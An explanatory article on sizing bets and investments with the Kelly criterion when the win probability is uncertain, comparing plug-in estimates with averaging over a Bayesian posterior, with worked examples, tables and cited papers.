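# Sizing bets and investments when the win probability is uncertain: point estimates versus averaging over a distribution

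## Bet size, growth and drawdown when the win probability is known

Bet sizing means choosing how much of one's wealth to put on a gamble or investment that looks favourable. Too small a stake gives up growth, and too large a stake can ruin a bettor even when every bet is favourable. The best-known rule, the Kelly criterion, was published in 1956 by John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, and calculates the stake from the probability of winning and the odds. A card counter at blackjack can calculate that probability fairly well, but someone who bets on football or buys shares has to estimate it. They can put a single best estimate into the formula, or they can describe the unknown probability by a distribution of possible values and average the results over it. The two methods sometimes give different stakes, and the difference can matter a good deal for growth and the risk of large losses.

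A bettor can repeat the same even-money bet as often as she likes, winning or losing one dollar for each dollar she bets. She has made 20 tiny trial bets and won 12, and must now choose her next stake, the fraction of her current wealth to bet. Her observed win rate, 12/20 = 0.60, is a point estimate, a single number used in place of the unknown win probability, p. For now, we assume that 0.60 is exactly right, because this makes the sizing rule easiest to follow. Her edge, the expected profit per unit staked, is then 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

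### The Kelly stake

If she wanted the highest possible average wealth, she would stake everything every time. Each all-in bet multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2, so after 20 bets the average is 38 times what she started with. But she ends with nothing unless she wins all 20 bets, which has a chance of about 1 in 27,000, so the whole average comes from that one outcome. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, say of staking everything that "the obvious answer has an obvious flaw". Staking the minimum makes ruin as unlikely as possible, but it also makes the expected gain as small as possible.

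Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over an unreliable private wire, early enough to bet on them, and who stakes the same fraction f of his capital each time. After W wins and L losses at even money, his capital is (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L times what it was at the start, regardless of their order. The logarithm of this factor, divided by the number of bets N, is (W/N) ln(1 + f) + (L/N) ln(1 − f). Over a long series, W/N approaches the win probability p, so this average approaches p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f). This limit is the growth rate, which is the expected logarithm of the factor by which one bet multiplies capital.

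Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. He denied that it describes how much the gambler enjoys money, though people often read it that way. He also said that a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, but not reinvest his winnings, should maximise his expected profit on each bet instead of the logarithm.

The same argument works at other odds. Let a winning bet pay b units of profit for each unit staked. The growth rate is

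g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

and its slope is pb/(1 + bf) − (1 − p)/(1 − f). At the peak the slope is zero, which means pb(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + bf). Multiplying out and collecting the terms in f leaves bf = bp − (1 − p), so the growth-maximising stake, the Kelly stake, is

f* = (bp − (1 − p)) / b

The curve bends downwards everywhere, so it has only one peak. The numerator is the edge, so the Kelly stake is the edge divided by the odds. At even money b is 1 and the formula reduces to 2p − 1, the edge itself, so our bettor's Kelly stake is 20% of her wealth. A bet at two to one with a 40% chance of winning has the same edge of 0.20, but its Kelly stake is only 10% because more of the profit comes from rarer wins. If the edge is zero or negative, the right stake is zero. Because f* equals p − (1 − p)/b, it is always below the chance of winning, a useful check that *Efficient Multivariate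 Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) also points out.

When p changes from one bet to the next, the bettor maximises growth by applying the Kelly formula afresh to each bet, as Edward Thorp notes in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006). For an investment whose price moves continuously, the growth-maximising fraction of wealth to invest is the expected return minus the interest rate, divided by the variance of the return. Thorp's rough figures for the American stock market were an 11% return, 6% interest and a 15% standard deviation, which give 0.05/0.0225, or about 2.2 times the investor's wealth. Investing that much requires heavy borrowing, and the calculation depends on an expected return that nobody can estimate to within a couple of percentage points.

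### What happens on either side of the peak

The table shows the results of various stakes for the even-money bettor when p really is 0.60. The third column gives her final wealth per dollar she started with, after 100 bets with the typical 60 wins. The last column uses a formula given below.

| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Chance of ever falling to half of starting wealth |
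| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.0088 | 2.4 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.0150 | 4.5 | 12.5% |
| 15% | 0.0188 | 6.6 | 31% |
| 20% | 0.0201 | 7.5 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.0188 | 6.6 | 66% |
| 30% | 0.0147 | 4.4 | 79% |
| 40% | −0.0024 | 0.78 | 100% |
| 50% | −0.0340 | 0.03 | 100% |

The growth rate changes little near its peak, so a stake 25% above or below the Kelly stake still gets about 94% of the maximum growth. For a small stake f, the growth rate is close to ef − f²/2, where e is the edge. This parabola peaks at the Kelly stake, f = e, and crosses zero at f = 2e. Staking c times the Kelly stake therefore gives a share of about c(2 − c) of the maximum growth, which is three quarters at both half Kelly and one and a half times Kelly, and zero at twice Kelly.

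In the example, the growth rate reaches zero at a stake of 38.9%, slightly under twice the Kelly stake. With a smaller edge, the zero-growth stake is nearly equal to twice the Kelly stake. For Thorp's coin, which wins 53% of the time, the Kelly stake is 6% and the growth rate reaches zero at 11.97%.

Beyond that point, wealth goes to zero with probability one if the betting continues, even though every bet has a positive expected profit. At a 40% stake, the bettor's expected wealth rises by 8% with each bet but her typical wealth falls, because a few very lucky runs pull up the average.

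The Kelly stake's advantage over nearby stakes becomes reliable only after many bets. When p = 0.60, a bettor who stakes 20%, the Kelly stake, has only about a 70% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10% after the same 100 bets. Raising that chance to 98% takes around 1,550 bets. When p = 0.51, Thorp's figures imply that reaching the same 98% chance takes about 160,000 bets.

Kelly proved that his gambler will eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that this doesn't mean everyone with a long horizon should bet this way, since a strategy can almost certainly leave its user richer and still be worse on average by that person's own valuation of gains and losses. Thorp (1971), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, agreed, and proved more generally that for any two investors whose valuations of money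 really differ, some investment exists on which they should choose differently. He argued only that anyone whose goal is the fastest long-run growth, or the shortest expected time to reach some large sum, should maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, and he thought those goals suited "many (but not all) investors". I think this settles the logical question, but not whether a given bettor can tolerate the swings.

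### The chance of a large loss

A drawdown is a fall in wealth from an earlier level. The simplest kind to calculate is a fall from the starting level. From bet to bet, the logarithm of wealth takes a random walk. When the edge is small, its average step is ef − f²/2 and the variance of a step is about f². Treat the walk as continuous, as Thorp does, and the chance that wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value is x raised to the power of twice the average step divided by the variance. Putting in the two expressions gives

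chance of ever falling to x = x^(2e/f − 1)

for stakes below twice the edge. At the full Kelly stake f equals e, the exponent is 1, and the chance is simply x. A full Kelly bettor has one chance in two of seeing her starting wealth halved at some point, and one chance in ten of seeing it fall to a tenth. The edge has dropped out entirely: a better bet means a larger Kelly stake, and the risk stays where it was. At twice Kelly the exponent is zero, so any fall, however deep, is certain to come.

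The derivation assumes a small edge, and 0.20 is not small. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) gives a bound that does not need this assumption. The bound uses the factor by which one bet multiplies wealth, raised to the power −λ for some positive λ and averaged over winning and losing. If that average is no more than 1, the chance of ever dropping below x is less than x^λ. For an even-money bet at full Kelly, the factor is 2p after a win and 2(1 − p) after a loss. With λ = 1, the average is p/(2p) + (1 − p)/(2(1 − p)) = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for any p, so the chance is below x however large the edge. For the example's 10% stake, λ = 3 gives an average of 0.6/1.1³ + 0.4/0.9³ = 0.9995, which is just under 1, so the chance is below x³.

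These figures cover only falls below the starting level. Anyone who keeps staking a fixed fraction will at some point see their wealth fall by half from a later peak, because losing streaks of every length eventually occur. At a 20% stake, four losses in a row cut the bettor's wealth by 59%.

### Fractional Kelly

In the table, stakes of 15% and 25% lead to practically the same growth, but the chance of the bankroll being halved is 31% with the first and 66% with the second. Thorp gives a similar comparison for 10,000 bets at p = 0.51, where the Kelly stake is 2%. Stakes of 1% and 3% give the same growth rate, but the chance of being no better off at the end than at the start is 6.7% with the first and 30.9% with the second. A bettor who is unsure which stake maximizes growth therefore does better to stake too little than too much.

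Fractional Kelly is the practice of staking a set share of the Kelly stake, most often half. *Who has the best probabilities?*, a 2025 paper on prediction tournaments, describes it equivalently as keeping a fixed part of the bank in cash and betting the full Kelly fraction of the rest. At half Kelly the drawdown formula's exponent is 3, so the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth falls from 1/2 to 1/8, while growth falls by a quarter. The chance of doubling one's money before halving it rises from 2/3 to 8/9. Thorp reports that most of the gamblers and investors he knew strongly preferred this tradeoff.

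One of the two reasons people give for staking less than Kelly is dislike of large swings, which applies even when p is known exactly. In *Long-term capital growth*, Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024) call Kelly's very large stakes its main disadvantage. Busseti and colleagues maximise growth subject to a ceiling on the chance of a given drawdown. For a single win-or-lose bet, their answer is always either full Kelly or some fraction of it, and the ceiling determines the fraction. In their simulations with more complicated bets, their method beats scaling all the Kelly stakes down by the same fraction.

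The other reason is that the bettor may have overestimated her edge, which Thorp believes happens more often than underestimating it. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) recommends fractional Kelly for this reason. Its example is a coin with a 52% chance of winning, where the full Kelly stake is 4% and the bettor stakes two thirds of that. The paper calls the choice of fraction arbitrary, which it is unless someone specifies how uncertain the edge is.

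### Uncertainty about the outcome and uncertainty about p

So far we have assumed that the bettor knows p, but all she actually has is a record of 12 wins in 20 bets. That record fits a worthless bet and a superb one about equally well. A fair coin lands heads 12 or more times in 20 tosses about 25% of the time, and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives 12 or fewer heads about 23% of the time.

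The bettor faces two kinds of uncertainty, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates with a coin that someone has just handed you. The next toss is random even if you know the coin is fair, and this randomness is called aleatory uncertainty. Your doubt about whether the coin is fair is called epistemic uncertainty. A thousand tosses would remove most of that doubt, but the next toss would be as random as ever. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classifies uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, by collecting more data or improving the model. By that test the bettor's doubt about p is epistemic, because each further bet will reduce it a little.

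She can describe this doubt with a distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is higher where she thinks p is more likely to be. Her distribution before she counts the 12 wins is the prior. If she thinks that people who offer even-money bets seldom give the other side much of an advantage, a reasonable prior is Beta(10, 10), whose height at each value of p is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)⁹. It is centred at 0.50, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.109. Starting with this prior is roughly like having already seen 10 wins and 10 losses.

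She then updates the prior with the record of 12 wins and 8 losses. For any given p, the chance of a particular sequence with that record is p¹²(1 − p)⁸. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, multiplies the prior by this chance, which gives a result proportional to p²¹(1 − p)¹⁷. This is the posterior, Beta(22, 18). In practice, she just adds the wins to the prior's first parameter and the losses to its second. The posterior mean is 22/40 = 0.55, and the standard deviation falls to 0.078.

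The posterior mean depends on the prior. It would be 0.59 with a flat prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, and 0.51 with a prior equivalent to 100 earlier wins and 100 losses, which is too strong for twenty bets to override.

*Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) explains what it means to assign a probability to a probability. A probability describes a person's state of information, and the uncertain p is the number she would adopt as her probability if she knew it. Because she doesn't know p, consistency requires her to use the mean of its distribution as the probability of a single occurrence. The bettor's probability of winning the next bet is therefore 0.55.

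Many problems do not have a neat curve like this one, so people use Monte Carlo averaging instead. A computer draws a value of p from the posterior, say 0.47, and calculates the result of a given stake for that value. It repeats this several thousand times with new draws and averages the results. The bettor can use this method to estimate the growth rate, her wealth after 100 bets or the chance that her wealth will be halved, for each stake she is considering.

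If she treats the observed 0.60 (12 wins in 20) as the true win probability, the Kelly formula gives a plug-in stake of 20%. Using the posterior mean of 0.55 instead gives 10%. If 0.55 is the true value, 20% is twice the Kelly stake, and she would be taking large risks for no growth. But the posterior also gives about a 26% chance that p is 0.50 or lower, in which case she shouldn't bet, and about the same chance that it is above 0.60, in which case even 20% is too little. Should she stake 20%, 10%, or less than 10% because she is so unsure of p?

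## Theory: averaging growth over a distribution of probabilities

If the bettor wants the fastest growth, she should stake 10%, the Kelly stake for her posterior mean of 0.55. The spread of her distribution around 0.55 doesn't affect the best stake on a single bet.

### Why only the mean matters

Suppose a bag holds two coins that look alike, one that wins 45% of the time and one that wins 65%. A bettor draws one at random and bets on a single toss. Her chance of winning is ½ × 0.45 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.55, the same as with a coin known to win 55% of the time, so the right stake is 10% in both cases. If she put the coin back and drew again before every toss, she would win 55% of her bets in the long run, and Kelly's argument would apply unchanged.

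The general proof takes a few lines. Let U(win) be how much she values her wealth after winning at stake f, and U(lose) how much she values it after losing. For a given p, her expected utility is

p × U(win) + (1 − p) × U(lose) = U(lose) + p × [U(win) − U(lose)]

Both utilities depend on f and the odds, but neither depends on p. For any fixed stake, expected utility is therefore a straight line in p, and the average of a straight line over a distribution is its height at the mean. Averaged over her posterior, her expected utility is

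U(lose) + (mean of p) × [U(win) − U(lose)]

which is what she would calculate if she knew that p equalled the mean. This holds at every stake, so the whole curve of expected utility against f is the same in both cases and peaks at the same place. With logarithmic utility, the curve is the growth rate. Averaged over the posterior in the example, it is 0.55 ln(1 + f) + 0.45 ln(1 − f). It peaks at f = 10%, where the expected growth is 0.0050 per bet. At the plug-in stake of 20%, it is −0.0001.

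Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang (2008), in *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game*, proved the even-money case for a p with two possible values and noted that extending it to any distribution is straightforward. They also showed that, with a flat prior, a bettor who has won w of L bets should stake (2w − L)/(L + 2) of the bankroll, which is 18% after 12 wins in 20. The stake is less than the whole bankroll even if the bettor has won every bet so far.

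Chu, Wu and Swartz (2018), in *Modified Kelly criteria*, reached the same answer using statistical estimation theory. They looked for the stake that gives up the least growth, averaged over the posterior, compared with the Kelly stake for the true p. Growth at the true Kelly stake doesn't depend on the stake the bettor chooses, so this is the same as maximising average growth. One example in their poster, *Modified Kelly Fraction*, has 100 wins in 180 bets, a prior worth 50 wins and 50 losses, and a profit of 0.909 per unit staked on each winning bet. The observed win rate of 55.6% gives a plug-in stake of 6.7%, while the posterior mean of 53.6% gives a stake of 2.5%.

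The proof doesn't require logarithmic utility. Power utility is a family of preferences with one risk-aversion number, where 1 gives logarithmic utility and higher numbers mean more caution. With risk aversion γ, the best even-money stake is

(p^(1/γ) − q^(1/γ)) / (p^(1/γ) + q^(1/γ))

where q is 1 − p. A bettor with γ = 2 and a probability of 0.55 should stake 5%, and she should stake the same 5% whether she has seen 20 bets or 20,000, as long as her mean is 0.55. A cautious person bets less because she dislikes losses, and her caution does not make the spread of p matter.

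Bets with more than two outcomes work the same way. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) averages the expected logarithm of wealth over uncertain win probabilities for every horse in a race. This gives the ordinary Kelly problem with each horse's mean probability in place of its estimated one.

The result holds only if the bettor chooses her stake for one bet at a time. If she places several bets at once whose results depend on the same unknown p, the spread of her distribution for p also matters. With logarithmic utility, the rule still holds when she bets repeatedly on the same unknown p and updates her distribution as she goes, as Browne and Whitt prove in *Portfolio Choice and the Bayesian Kelly Criterion*.

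### Two reasons people expect the spread to matter

A bet with an unknown probability need not be riskier than one with a known probability, though many people feel it must be. The economist Karl Whelan makes this point on his page *Research on Economics of Sports Betting*, where he summarizes his 2025 paper *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*. An even-money bet of one dollar returns +1 or −1, and when the chance of winning is 0.55 the variance of the result is 4 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.990. If p is uncertain but averages 0.55, the variance is still 0.990, but it has two parts. In the example, the randomness of the toss contributes 0.966 on average and doubt about p contributes 0.024. The first part is smaller than 0.990 because p is sometimes far from one half, where results are more predictable, and this exactly offsets the variance that the doubt adds.

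Another argument starts from the fact that staking too much reduces growth more than staking too little. *Why fractional Kelly?*, a web post with interactive simulations, applies it to a bet that wins about 70% of the time, give or take 5 points. The Kelly stake is 40% at p = 0.70 and 30% at p = 0.65. If overbetting is the worse mistake, it seems a bettor who is unsure of p should lean towards the smaller stake.

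When p is known, overbetting reduces growth more than underbetting by the same amount. At p = 0.70, where the best stake is 40%, staking 50% loses 0.0064 of growth per bet and staking 30% loses 0.0056. A bettor who is uncertain about p has to choose one stake for all its possible values. Suppose she stakes 40% and p is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.75. If p is 0.65, she has overbet and loses 0.0058. If it is 0.75, she has underbet and loses slightly more, 0.0062. Whether she should change her stake depends on the slope of the growth curve at 40%, which is −0.119 if p is 0.65 and +0.119 if p is 0.75. A slightly smaller stake would gain as much in one case as it would lose in the other, so she should stay at 40%.

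Some calculations do show that uncertainty calls for a smaller stake, but they usually average over something other than the possible values of p. In a research note, Steven Morse draws on a paper by Baker and McHale to choose a fraction of the Kelly stake based on how uncertain the bettor is. Baker and McHale hold the true p fixed and vary the bettor's estimate of it. Their calculation applies to someone who puts raw estimates into the Kelly formula and wants to know how far to reduce the stakes. A bettor who has combined her data with a sensible prior has already made that reduction.

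*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), a paper on quantitative investing, shows that betting a fraction s²/(s² + τ²) of Kelly on a raw estimate is the same as betting full Kelly on the posterior mean. Here s is the spread of true edges among the strategies the investor might be considering, and τ is the typical error of her estimate. When s and τ are equal, the fraction is one half. This is the case for the even-money bettor, whose prior and record each carry the weight of 20 bets. Half Kelly on the observed 0.60 is 10%, and so is full Kelly on the posterior mean of 0.55. If she halved the 10% again because she was unsure of p, she would be correcting for the same uncertainty twice.

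Since only the mean matters, a bad prior can greatly reduce growth. Medo and colleagues calculated the expected growth of a bettor who uses a flat prior and looks only at the last L results. Her growth is negative unless L is at least 1,761 when the true p is 0.51, or 438 when it is 0.52. A flat prior gives extreme win rates far too much weight for most real bets, so she stakes far too much after a lucky run. Medo and colleagues suggest ruling out very high values of p in the prior, though she would then bet too little if p really were that high.

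### Three calculations called Monte Carlo Kelly

"Monte Carlo Kelly" can refer to at least three calculations, which give different stakes from the same draws. For example, five draws of p might be 0.41, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.67, with a mean of 0.55.

For each possible stake, the bettor calculates the growth rate at each of the five draws and averages the results. She then picks the stake with the highest average, which by the proof above is the Kelly stake for the mean, 10%.

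She calculates a Kelly stake for each draw, which gives −18%, 4%, 10%, 20% and 34%, and then averages them. She can't bet a negative amount, so she replaces −18% with zero, and the average is 13.6%. If she had kept the negative stake, the average would have been 10%, the same as the stake at the average p, because the Kelly stake is linear in p.

**Taking a low percentile.** She sorts the stakes, again setting negative ones to zero, and picks one near the bottom. With five draws, the second-lowest stake is 4%.

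With the full posterior from the example, averaging growth gives a stake of 10%, averaging the stakes gives about 12.5%, and the 25th percentile of the stakes is zero.

| Calculation | Stake | Expected growth per bet | What the stake achieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plug-in, p = 0.60 | 20% | −0.0001 | Highest growth if p really is 0.60 |
| Averaging growth | 10% | 0.0050 | Highest expected growth given the posterior |
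| Averaging stakes | 12.5% | 0.0047 | Smallest average squared distance from the true Kelly stake |
| 25th percentile of stakes | 0% | 0 | At least a 75% chance of not staking too much |

The extra 2.5 points in the averaged stakes come entirely from setting negative stakes to zero, which happens in about 26% of the draws. If p is 0.42, the bet loses money on average, and a bettor who stakes 10% on it does worse than on a fair bet. Setting the stake for that draw to zero ignores this difference. The 12.5% stake would be right if every p below 0.50 were exactly 0.50.

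The same thing shows up in the loss function. The small-stake approximation to the growth rate, ef − f²/2, equals e²/2 − (f − e)²/2, where e is the edge, so the growth she gives up is about half the squared distance between her stake and the edge, even when the edge is negative. The stake that minimises the average squared distance is the mean edge, 10%. If she instead measures the distance from the Kelly stake, which is zero when the edge is negative, she gets 12.5%. Chu and colleagues list this squared distance as one alternative loss function. Another is the absolute distance between the two stakes, which leads to the median, 10.2%. They found that the choice of loss function can change the stake considerably.

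Averaging the stakes gives the average amount she would bet if someone told her the true p before each bet and let her decline the bad ones. Nobody will tell her p, so she should not bet this amount. In the example, the mistake reduces expected growth by only 6%, but the loss is larger when there is less data. *Bayesian Kelly Criterion* (Lefler, 2026) uses a trading record of 7 wins in 12 with a weak prior centred on 0.50. The raw win rate of 58.3% gives a plug-in stake of 16.7%, and the posterior mean of 56.25% gives 12.5%. Averaging the stakes gives about 17.3%, which is more than the plug-in stake even though averaging is meant to allow for uncertainty.

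Lefler recommends the 25th percentile of 10,000 such stakes, which for this record is zero, and tests it by simulation. He describes it as optimal if the true win rate p lies in the upper three quarters of the distribution. This is too generous, because for p in that range the stake never exceeds the Kelly stake but can be far below it. The rule does limit the chance of overbetting, which in the example is about one half at a 10% stake and about three quarters at 20%.

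The percentile rule is optimal if each point above the true Kelly stake is three times as bad as each point below it, but it doesn't maximise expected growth. Raising the stake slightly is a mistake if the true Kelly stake is lower and an improvement if it is higher. The best stake is therefore where three times the probability of a mistake equals the probability of an improvement, which is the 25th percentile. In the example, raising the stake from zero is a mistake with probability 0.26 and an improvement with probability 0.74. Three times 0.26 is 0.78, which exceeds 0.74, so she doesn't bet. Chu and colleagues include asymmetric penalties like this in their list. But overbetting doesn't reduce growth by anything like three times as much as underbetting by the same amount, so a bettor who uses the percentile rule needs another reason to penalise overbetting so heavily.

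One such reason is to guard against the worst plausible case. *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling* (2018) chooses the bet with the highest expected log growth under the worst distribution in a given set. For a single bet with p somewhere between a low and a high value, the worst case for any positive stake is the low value, so the robust stake is the Kelly stake for that value. If the low value is the 25th percentile of the posterior, the robust stake is the same as the percentile rule's. The paper connects its approach with ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Someone with that preference cares about the spread, and the linearity proof doesn't apply to her because she doesn't average utility over her distribution.

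The growth lost by following the percentile rule is easiest to see over many different bets. If a bettor is offered 100 unrelated bets, each with the same posterior as the example, she declines them all under the percentile rule. If she instead stakes 10% on each, one after another, her typical wealth grows by a factor of about 1.65. The rule gives up less growth when there is more evidence. With the mean still at 0.55 and a hundred times as much evidence, the 25th percentile stake is 8.9%.

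The bettor can still use the spread of the simulated stakes to judge how much she could learn from more data, but it isn't a reason to bet less now. Before negative values are set to zero, the stakes in the example have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Sinclair, in *Confidence intervals for the Kelly criterion*, calculates the variance of an estimated Kelly stake directly.

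### When simulation is needed

Monte Carlo averaging is unnecessary for the even-money example. The posterior mean is 22/40, and averaging 10,000 random draws of p would give 0.55 with a small random error. Simulation becomes useful when p comes from a nonlinear model with uncertain inputs.

Logistic regression is the usual example. To estimate a football team's chance of winning, it adds up the effects of factors such as form and home advantage to get the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then converts them into a probability. The conversion follows a curve that is flat near 0 and 1 and steepest at one half. Suppose the central estimate of the log-odds is 0.85, which converts to a probability of 0.70, and its standard error is 1, which is large, about what an estimate from only five bets would have. Raising the log-odds by one standard error gives 1.85, a probability of 0.86, and lowering them by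 one gives −0.15, a probability of 0.46. The probability rises by 16 points but falls by 24, so its average over the whole distribution must be below 0.70.

This average has no simple formula, so the bettor estimates it by simulation. She draws log-odds from a normal distribution with mean 0.85 and standard deviation 1, converts each draw to a probability, and averages the probabilities to get about 0.67. At even money, the Kelly stake is then 34%, instead of the 40% she would get from a probability of 0.70. Betting 40% would reduce her expected growth by about 4%.

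The stake shrinks here only because the mean probability has fallen. For probabilities below one half, averaging raises the mean instead. For example, a long shot with a central estimate of 0.30, the same standard error, and odds of 3 to 1 has a mean probability of about 0.33, so the Kelly stake rises from 6.7% to 10.8%. Averaging can therefore lead a bettor who mostly backs outsiders to bet more. In Metel's horse-race study, averaging raised the amount bet by 4%.

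The correction is smaller when the standard error is smaller. With a standard error of 0.3 in the log-odds, averaging lowers the central estimate of 0.70 only to about 0.696 and the stake to 39%. Metel's model used thousands of races, and averaging changed a horse's probability by a mean of 0.0012 and a maximum of 0.0196. The simulation is therefore hardly worth running for a well-estimated model, and errors in the model itself probably matter more.

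The stake also depends on whether 0.70 is the mean probability. In *Why fractional Kelly?*, p has a normal distribution with a mean of 0.70, so the stake stays at 40%. In the logistic example, 0.70 is the probability at the middle value of the log-odds, not the mean probability. A bettor should find out which of these her software reports before simulating anything. Most regression programs give the probability at the central estimate.

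Plotted against the rate of return, wealth after a long period curves much more sharply than a logistic curve. *Asset Allocation in Finance* (Jacquier and Polson, 2012) describes forecasters who estimate the average return on shares and then compound it for decades. A dollar grows to $160 over 75 years at 7% a year, and to $454 at 8.5%, so overestimating the return adds far more to the forecast than underestimating it by the same amount takes away. With 75 years of data and a yearly volatility of 16%, the paper's formulas imply that this method overstates expected final wealth by an average factor of 2.6.

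### Choosing the stake, step by step

1. Describe what is uncertain by a distribution. For a simple record of wins and losses, this is the posterior for p. For a model, it is the distribution of the model's coefficients.
2. Draw a value from the distribution, and calculate the probability of winning this particular bet from it.
3. Repeat several thousand times and average the probabilities. If a formula gives the mean, as with 22/40, use the formula and skip the simulation.
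4. Check that the average is stable. Metel ran two separate sets of 20,000 draws and added more until they agreed to within 0.0001.
5. Put the average into the Kelly formula, or into the formula for whatever utility the bettor has. If the result is negative, don't bet. Negative stakes become zero only at this point, after the averaging.
6. If the full stake would bring larger drawdowns than she can accept, reduce it, and do so for that reason alone.

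For the even-money bettor, the first three steps give a win probability of 0.55, and the fifth gives a stake of 10%. If the drawdown risk of full Kelly is too high for her, she can halve the stake to 5%.

She can also calculate the growth at every draw for each stake from 0% to 100% and plot the averages. For a single bet, the plot must peak at the Kelly stake for the mean probability, so this longer method is a good test of the code. If the peak is elsewhere, there is probably a bug, and a common one is setting negative stakes to zero inside the loop. She needs the longer method when she must fix one stake for a whole series of bets on the same unknown p and cares about something other than growth, such as the chance of a large drawdown, because these quantities are not linear in p.

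## Theory: updating the probability while betting

The 10% stake is right only for the bettor's next bet, because the result of that bet will change her distribution for p. Browne and Whitt proved in 1996 that, with logarithmic utility, the best stake at each step is the Kelly stake for the posterior mean at that step. Even if she plans to keep betting, she doesn't reduce the stake for her uncertainty or increase it for what she may learn later.

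At even money, the bettor stakes a fraction 2m − 1 of her current wealth, where m is the current posterior mean. She starts from Beta(22, 18), which has a mean of 22/40 = 0.55, and stakes 10%. If she wins, her distribution becomes Beta(23, 18), the mean rises to 23/41 = 0.561, and her second stake is 12.2%. If she loses, the mean falls to 22/41 = 0.537 and her second stake is 7.3%. Each further result moves the stake by less, because it is a smaller share of her total evidence.

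### Why she can treat each bet as the last

Wealth after N bets is the starting wealth multiplied by N factors, one for each bet. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

ln(final wealth) = ln(starting wealth) + ln(factor 1) + ln(factor 2) + … + ln(factor N)

Her stake on the fifth bet appears only in the fifth term. Given the first four results, the expected value of that term is m ln(1 + f) + (1 − m) ln(1 − f), where m is her mean at that point, and this is largest at f = 2m − 1. Every other stake also appears only in its own term, so she maximises the expected sum by maximising each term separately.

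Besides the logarithm, this argument assumes that her stake affects neither the later results nor what she gets to see. A football match fits both assumptions, since she learns the score whether or not she has bet on it.

The result is older and more general than the even-money case. Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *A General Investment Model*, considered an investor who divides her money among any number of investments and a bank account, where the returns may depend on one another in any way. They worked backwards from the last period, in which she maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. The amount this adds to her expected log wealth doesn't depend on how rich she is, so the problem has the same form in every earlier period. Treating each period as the last, which they call the myopic rule, is therefore optimal for logarithmic utility without further conditions. To show the same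 for other power utilities, they need extra conditions that a bettor with an unknown p doesn't meet.

### Wealth as a comparison of two predictions

Now let the bettor back either side. When her mean is below one half, she bets on losing, and the stake is 1 − 2m. Her wealth is then easy to calculate. A stake of 2m − 1 multiplies wealth by 2m after a win and by 2(1 − m) after a loss, which is twice the probability she gave to the result that occurred. A fair coin gives each result a probability of one half, so the factor is her probability divided by the fair coin's. Multiplying over all the bets gives

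wealth / starting wealth = (probability her model gave the whole sequence) / (probability a fair coin gives it)

Two bets are enough to check this. If she wins both, her wealth is 1.10 × 1.122 = 1.234 times its starting value. Two wins have probability 0.55 × 0.561 = 0.3085 under her model and 0.25 with a fair coin, and the ratio of these probabilities is also 1.234. A win followed by a loss leaves her with 0.966 times her starting wealth. A loss followed by a win leaves her with the same amount, because the two orders are equally likely under her model.

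The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any sequence of results, even one not generated by a fixed p. It also extends to other odds. In *Adaptive Strategies in Kelly's Horse Races Model*, Despons, Peliti and Lacoste (2022) study a gambler who spreads all his money over the horses in a race in proportion to his estimated probabilities. If the bookmaker takes no margin, each race multiplies his wealth by his probability for the winner divided by the probability implied by the odds. With two horses at even money, this strategy is equivalent to our bettor's, since putting 55% on one horse and 45% on the other has the same result as staking 10% on the first.

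*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes testing a claimed probability distribution by betting against it with real or play money. The factor by which the money is multiplied is always a likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, and multiplying it by 100 might be conclusive. A growing bankroll is therefore evidence for the bettor's model over a fair coin, and a shrinking one suggests that the fair coin describes the results better.

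A bettor who updates has the same wealth at every step as if she had divided her money at the start among many gamblers who never update. Each gambler stakes the Kelly amount for a different fixed value of p on every bet, and his share of the starting money equals the weight her initial distribution puts on that value. The gamblers whose values are near the truth come to hold most of the total. Despons and colleagues show that their learning gambler's strategy is the universal portfolio, an investment method by the information theorist Thomas Cover that averages over all fixed portfolios in this way. *Bayesian logistic betting strategy against probability forecasting* (2012) makes the same identification for Bayesian betting strategies in general.

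The table shows how much she would have after 100 more bets, per dollar, for several numbers of wins. The last column shows the most she could have had with any fixed stake on either side.

| Wins in 100 | Updates after each bet | Stays at 10% throughout | Best fixed stake in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 70 | 517 | 33 | 3,700 |

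With 50 or 60 wins, the bettor who stays at 10% ends up with more money than the one who updates, because 10% was close to the right bet and she put no money behind gamblers with extreme views. The bettor who updates does better when p is far from 0.55. With 40 wins, she has switched to betting on the other side and made a small profit, while the one who stayed at 10% has lost 92% of her money.

### How far her wealth can fall

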